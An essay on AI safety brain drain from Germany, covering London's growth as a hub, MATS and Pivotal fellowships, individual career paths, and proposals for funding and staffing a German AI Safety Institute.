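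London is easier to reach from Germany than the Bay Area, and it now has most kinds of AI safety employer. Britain's AI Security Institute is there, as are Google DeepMind, BlueDot Impact and one of the two MATS offices. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared office much like Teamwork, but devoted to AI safety. The Bay Area has similar offices, including Constellation in Berkeley and Mox in San Francisco, as well as the headquarters of Anthropic and OpenAI.

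American AI companies expanded quickly in London in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic took offices for 800 people, about four times its staff there at the time, and that OpenAI opened its first permanent British office. AI companies signed leases for 565,000 square feet in the first four months of the year, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. Most of the people in these offices will not work on safety, and companies sometimes rent more space than they fill. But a German researcher who wants to join Anthropic may no longer have to move to California.

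These companies are growing even though Britain seems to be losing some of its general appeal. The consultancy BCG found that Britain remained among the top three destinations for AI professionals but had lost ground, while Germany had risen to third place for research talent. Someone going by BCG's ranking might well choose Germany, but London still has many more AI safety jobs.

Pivotal Research moved its fellowship, but not the whole organisation, to London for much the same reason. It had run the programme in Switzerland, where few people worked on global catastrophic risks. The organisers wanted fellows to be around many others in the field, which London, and especially LISA, offered.

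The organisers had also concluded from experience that a fellowship is a poor way to start a new hub, because it brings people to a city for a few months and gives them little reason to stay when it ends. They published no figures, but the explanation is convincing. Fellows need jobs afterwards, and two or three local employers cannot hire ten of them every summer. The organisers still saw value in having AI safety work in more places and were considering other projects outside the hubs. Zurich still has a shared office for EA and AI safety with about 15 desks.

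### Reasons for moving

Work is the most obvious reason to move. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang et al., 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading AI conferences and found that professional opportunities most often influenced where they would move. The survey covered AI researchers in general, but professional opportunities should matter even more in AI safety because it has so few employers.

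Someone who spends 12 weeks at MATS and then gets an extension may stay in London or Berkeley for more than a year. By then the fellow has friends there, perhaps a partner, and colleagues who hear about jobs early. In the alumni survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Mainly engaged and successful alumni responded, so the survey probably overstates the benefits of MATS. But the answers suggest that much of the benefit comes from being known to people in the field, most of whom live in a few cities.

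Needing a mentor is a weaker reason to move than it seems. Pivotal's organisers thought leaving Switzerland would make little difference to mentoring, because they expected most of it to happen online anyway. Germany also has many academics who could supervise AI research. Of the 111 prominent researchers Maham and colleagues identified, 20 worked in Saarbrücken, 16 each in Munich and Tübingen, and only eight in Berlin. Few of them will be specialists in AI safety, but a student who needs a machine learning supervisor may do better in Saarbrücken than in Berlin, even though Berlin has the most meetups.

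Colleagues are harder to replace online. The Foundational Research Institute moved from Berlin to London in 2019 partly to be near other researchers, and Pivotal made the same choice for its fellows. A researcher in Berlin can have a weekly call with a mentor in California and still have nobody to ask between calls why an experiment has failed.

Pay explains less of why people leave. Most of the fellowship alumni in Clay's data who stayed in the field worked for nonprofits, which seldom match the salaries at large AI companies, and rents in London and San Francisco are much higher than in Berlin. The large companies do pay far more than a German university or ministry, and Pralle and colleagues cite an estimate by the payroll company Rise that compensation for AI safety specialists has increased by 45 per cent since 2023. But someone whose main aim was money could join an AI company's product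 team instead of working on safety. Pay probably matters most for experienced people with a family and a mortgage, who have to consider a fall in income as well as a move.

Cankaya, a researcher who gave money to SAIGE, commented that the problem in Germany seemed to be "a pure funding issue", since the talent was already there. More money would help. SAIGE turned away 47 people who had offered to mentor projects because it could not manage more. But a funder can pay for ten junior posts in Berlin much faster than it can find experienced people to supervise them. Applicants do not normally have to live near a funder, but living nearby may help, because a grantmaker with little time will find it easier to judge someone they have already met.

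Visa requirements are mainly a reason to stay. German citizens need a visa to take a job in the United States and, since Britain left the EU, in London too. MATS offers fellows immigration support for its Berkeley office, but this does not guarantee them the right to work there after the fellowship. Pal and colleagues think that recent changes to American visa policy may be pushing people towards other countries. If so, some Germans who would once have gone to Berkeley may now choose London or stay in Germany.

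Robert Kralisch has observed that German culture discourages risky career choices. This caution helps explain why so many qualified people never try to enter the field, but it does little to explain emigration, since a cautious engineer is unlikely to leave a permanent job for a three-month fellowship in another country.

Germany has too few people to fill its AI jobs outside safety. The OECD reports that AI vacancies there stay open longer than those in other sectors. A machine learning graduate in Munich can therefore find work in Germany quite easily, but very little of it is in AI safety.

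### Five careers

The following five cases illustrate the main choices but are not a representative sample. All five people have had some contact with German groups, so the cases leave out anyone who left and had no further contact with those groups.

Tilman Räuker works in London as co-director of Pivotal Research and helps run a fellowship that takes people out of Germany for nine weeks or longer. Berlin had no such programme, but Räuker also works with Safe AI Germany as an adviser and mentor, and planned to share lessons from Pivotal in the Berlin talk.

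Naci Cankaya took part in MATS and now works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long studied the dangers of advanced AI. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Cankaya credits the programme with improving their research experience, network and confidence "immeasurably". Organisations tend to feature satisfied alumni on their front pages, but these reasons match those in the survey. Cankaya also told SAIGE that "brain drain has been massive lately" and offered to give much more if it would help AI safety in Germany get started.

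Guy, the AI Safety Berlin organiser who works on model security for the SL5 Task Force, lives in Berlin. Anyone there could attend GuyP's talk in July 2025 and ask questions. Few people specialise in security against the most powerful attackers, so a beginner would normally have to travel to meet one.

Martin Milbradt also lives in Berlin, where he builds the local community and works as a contractor for AI safety organisations. Contracting lets people stay without waiting for an employer to open a German office. But it is usually less secure than a permanent job, and freelancers in Germany have to arrange much of their own insurance and pension.

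Manon Kempermann stayed in German research for her master's thesis, and could find a supervisor, a research topic and experience of running programmes without leaving the country. Her next step after the thesis will be a harder test of whether Germany can keep people, because it has many more options for master's students than for graduates looking for a first full-time job in AI safety.

Someone in Kempermann's position could stay in academia. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, whose latest figures run to the end of 2023, ranks Germany fourth in the world for published AI safety research, behind the United States, China and Britain. That is high for a country with so few AI safety organisations. But a count of academic papers will include much work on subjects such as robustness and miss much of what companies and nonprofits publish on their own websites. The ranking still suggests that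 Germany has research groups where someone could work on AI safety, even if the groups call it something else.

### People who stay but leave the field

Public discussion of brain drain is mostly about people who emigrate. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez told SAIGE about others who take other work at home or never hear of the field. They probably far outnumber those who emigrate, though the evidence is indirect.

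MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Some of the other applicants will have won a place elsewhere or tried again. Most presumably went back to a degree or a job, and an applicant in Germany would have had plenty of ordinary AI jobs to choose from. AI Safety Collab lost people much earlier. More than half of the applicants to its winter 2023 course either never came or stopped coming, and moving to London is unlikely to explain all of those losses.

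These people need different kinds of help. Someone with a job offer from Anthropic in London might stay for a similar job in Berlin, but a meetup will not make much difference to that decision. A rejected MATS applicant might need another project and a better reference. An engineer who has never heard of the field needs an introduction to it, and a parent who cannot move needs a remote job or an employer nearby.

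*There should be more AI safety hubs* argues for helping people who cannot move. A student can move to California fairly easily, but someone in mid-career may have a partner with a job, children at school and parents who need care. If most AI safety jobs require relocation, the field loses many of the experienced people its members say it needs. A local office can give such people a place to work for a remote employer and meet potential co-founders.

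### Whether a departure is a loss

Someone's move to a hub may benefit the field as a whole, because a researcher with better colleagues, more computing power and easier access to AI companies may do better work, and anyone can use the results. A reliable way to detect deception in AI models would protect people in Germany equally well whether a team in London or Berlin found it. *There should be more AI safety hubs* concedes that the benefits of concentration could be large enough to make new hubs harmful if they draw people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London.

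Concentration also has drawbacks. The same essay argues that people who all live in one place tend to think alike, and that the differences between the British and Bay Area communities lead to better debate. This is plausible, but a third community in Berlin would help only if it developed its own ideas. It might not add much variety if most of its members worked remotely with people in Berkeley.

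Germany can still use the published results of researchers who leave, but an organiser who moves away can no longer host meetups or introduce newcomers to local professors. Policy expertise transfers even less well between countries. Manuel Allgaier and Janis Hecker found at least ten AI governance professionals in Berlin. If the total is close to ten, losing two would mean losing about a fifth of them, and a British expert who had never worked with a German ministry could not easily replace them.

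When a researcher leaves Germany, the field's gain can differ from Germany's loss. Suppose a researcher would do ten years' worth of useful work in Berlin over the next decade, but 50 per cent more in London. In Berlin, the researcher might also run a local group and recruit newcomers, who would enter the field after five years and work in Germany for the remaining five.

| What the researcher would have done in Berlin | Years of AI safety work Germany loses | Effect of the move on the whole field |
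| --- | --- | --- |
| A job outside AI safety | 0 | Gains 15 |
| Research only | 10 | Gains 5 |
| Research, and recruiting one newcomer | 15 | No change |
| Research, and recruiting two newcomers | 20 | Loses 5 |

The top row may be the most realistic for many graduates, because Germany has so few AI safety jobs. German AI safety loses nothing when someone leaves who would otherwise have joined a car company. The bottom rows are more likely to apply to people who already run a successful group, who are often the first people employers abroad want to hire.

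The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Nobody has measured whether researchers get 50 per cent more done in London. If an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled the London job, the last column falls by 15 in every row, and the move no longer helps the field even in the best case. But the researcher might also recruit or train people in London, which the table doesn't include.

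People who leave can also stay involved in Germany or return later. Joschka Braun and Vazquez Nuñez, who both took part in MATS, offered to mentor for SAIGE. Online mentoring takes a few hours a month and lets people who trained in a hub help beginners in Germany. It is less useful to someone who needs a colleague to work with in person or an expert who can visit a ministry at short notice.

A German field-builder could reasonably help people leave if their best opportunity is abroad, while trying harder to keep organisers and policy specialists. A fair count of its successes would then include both the people who left and those who returned after a few years in London with experience and contacts. Nobody has published a figure for either group.

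### What might keep people in Germany

Remote work already keeps some people in Berlin. Besides Guy and Milbradt, AI Safety Berlin's speaker Markov lives in the city and works for CeSIA in France. In the discussion of jobs outside London and San Francisco, someone from the Center on Long-Term Risk said it was open to remote work and had taken one fully remote summer fellow the year before, though it still preferred fellows to come to London.

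Short programmes have become somewhat less flexible about remote work. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* described a cohort of 36 people split between London, Berkeley and remote work. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* still listed remote participation as one of three options, depending on the mentor, but MATS now allows it only in exceptional cases. People in Germany may find it easier to work remotely once they have established a reputation.

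The Foresight Institute ties most of its grants to work at its Berlin node, which gives researchers a reason to be in the city, and SAIGE hopes to start a residential fellowship there. Pivotal's experience in Switzerland suggests that, without local organisations that employ people year-round, a fellowship would still help build the field but would not keep many people in Germany.

The German AI Safety and Security Institute could become the most important of these employers. Germany's digital minister has said the government wants "top expertise from world-class experts". In principle, the institute could offer permanent posts, access to unreleased models and direct influence on the federal government, none of which Berlin's nonprofits can offer.

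Pay is an obstacle because a rule known as the *Besserstellungsverbot* normally prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government. SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, already has this form, and a special law lets it decide for itself to pay more when it has compelling reasons. KIRA, a German centre that studies AI risks, also recommends a company on this model and an exemption from the pay rule in *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register. Parliament would have to grant the exemption, because the legal form alone does not provide one.

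Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and then at least €75 million a year, partly to pay competitive salaries. Britain's institute has £66 million a year and can pay more than the rest of the civil service. If the German institute received €75 million a year and spent half of it on staff, at €150,000 each including employer's costs, it could employ 250 people. That would be nearly a quarter of the field as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* measured it. But the €75 million is an industry association's request, and in July 2026 the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal structure.

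For now the institute is much smaller than these plans. A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that it was already operating, but only as a "virtual" institution that relied on existing capacity at the cybersecurity agency and the network regulator. Pralle and colleagues don't say how many new posts it will have. An institute that starts with staff from other agencies probably has few openings for someone who has just finished a fellowship.

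The German AI Safety Institute's early work may also suit only part of the AI safety community. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* describes the aim as assessing how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. Students from Saarbrücken, which has a large security research centre, would be well prepared for this. A researcher interested in loss of control would have to wait for the broader second phase the government has promised. Some of the work could involve classified material, which may favour German citizens and exclude some of the international researchers who are most likely to leave.

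The government has not said where the second phase will be. Saarland and Bavaria both campaigned for the institute, and Saarland offered to help with the rent. Saarbrücken would be convenient for the students and professors already there, and a large employer could help the local AI safety group more than visiting speakers could. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute has to advise ministries quickly and may find it easier to recruit in the capital. Berlin also has the shared offices and most of the governance specialists. Splitting the institute between Berlin and Saarbrücken would satisfy more politicians, but it would leave fewer colleagues in each city, and a lack of colleagues is one reason people leave.
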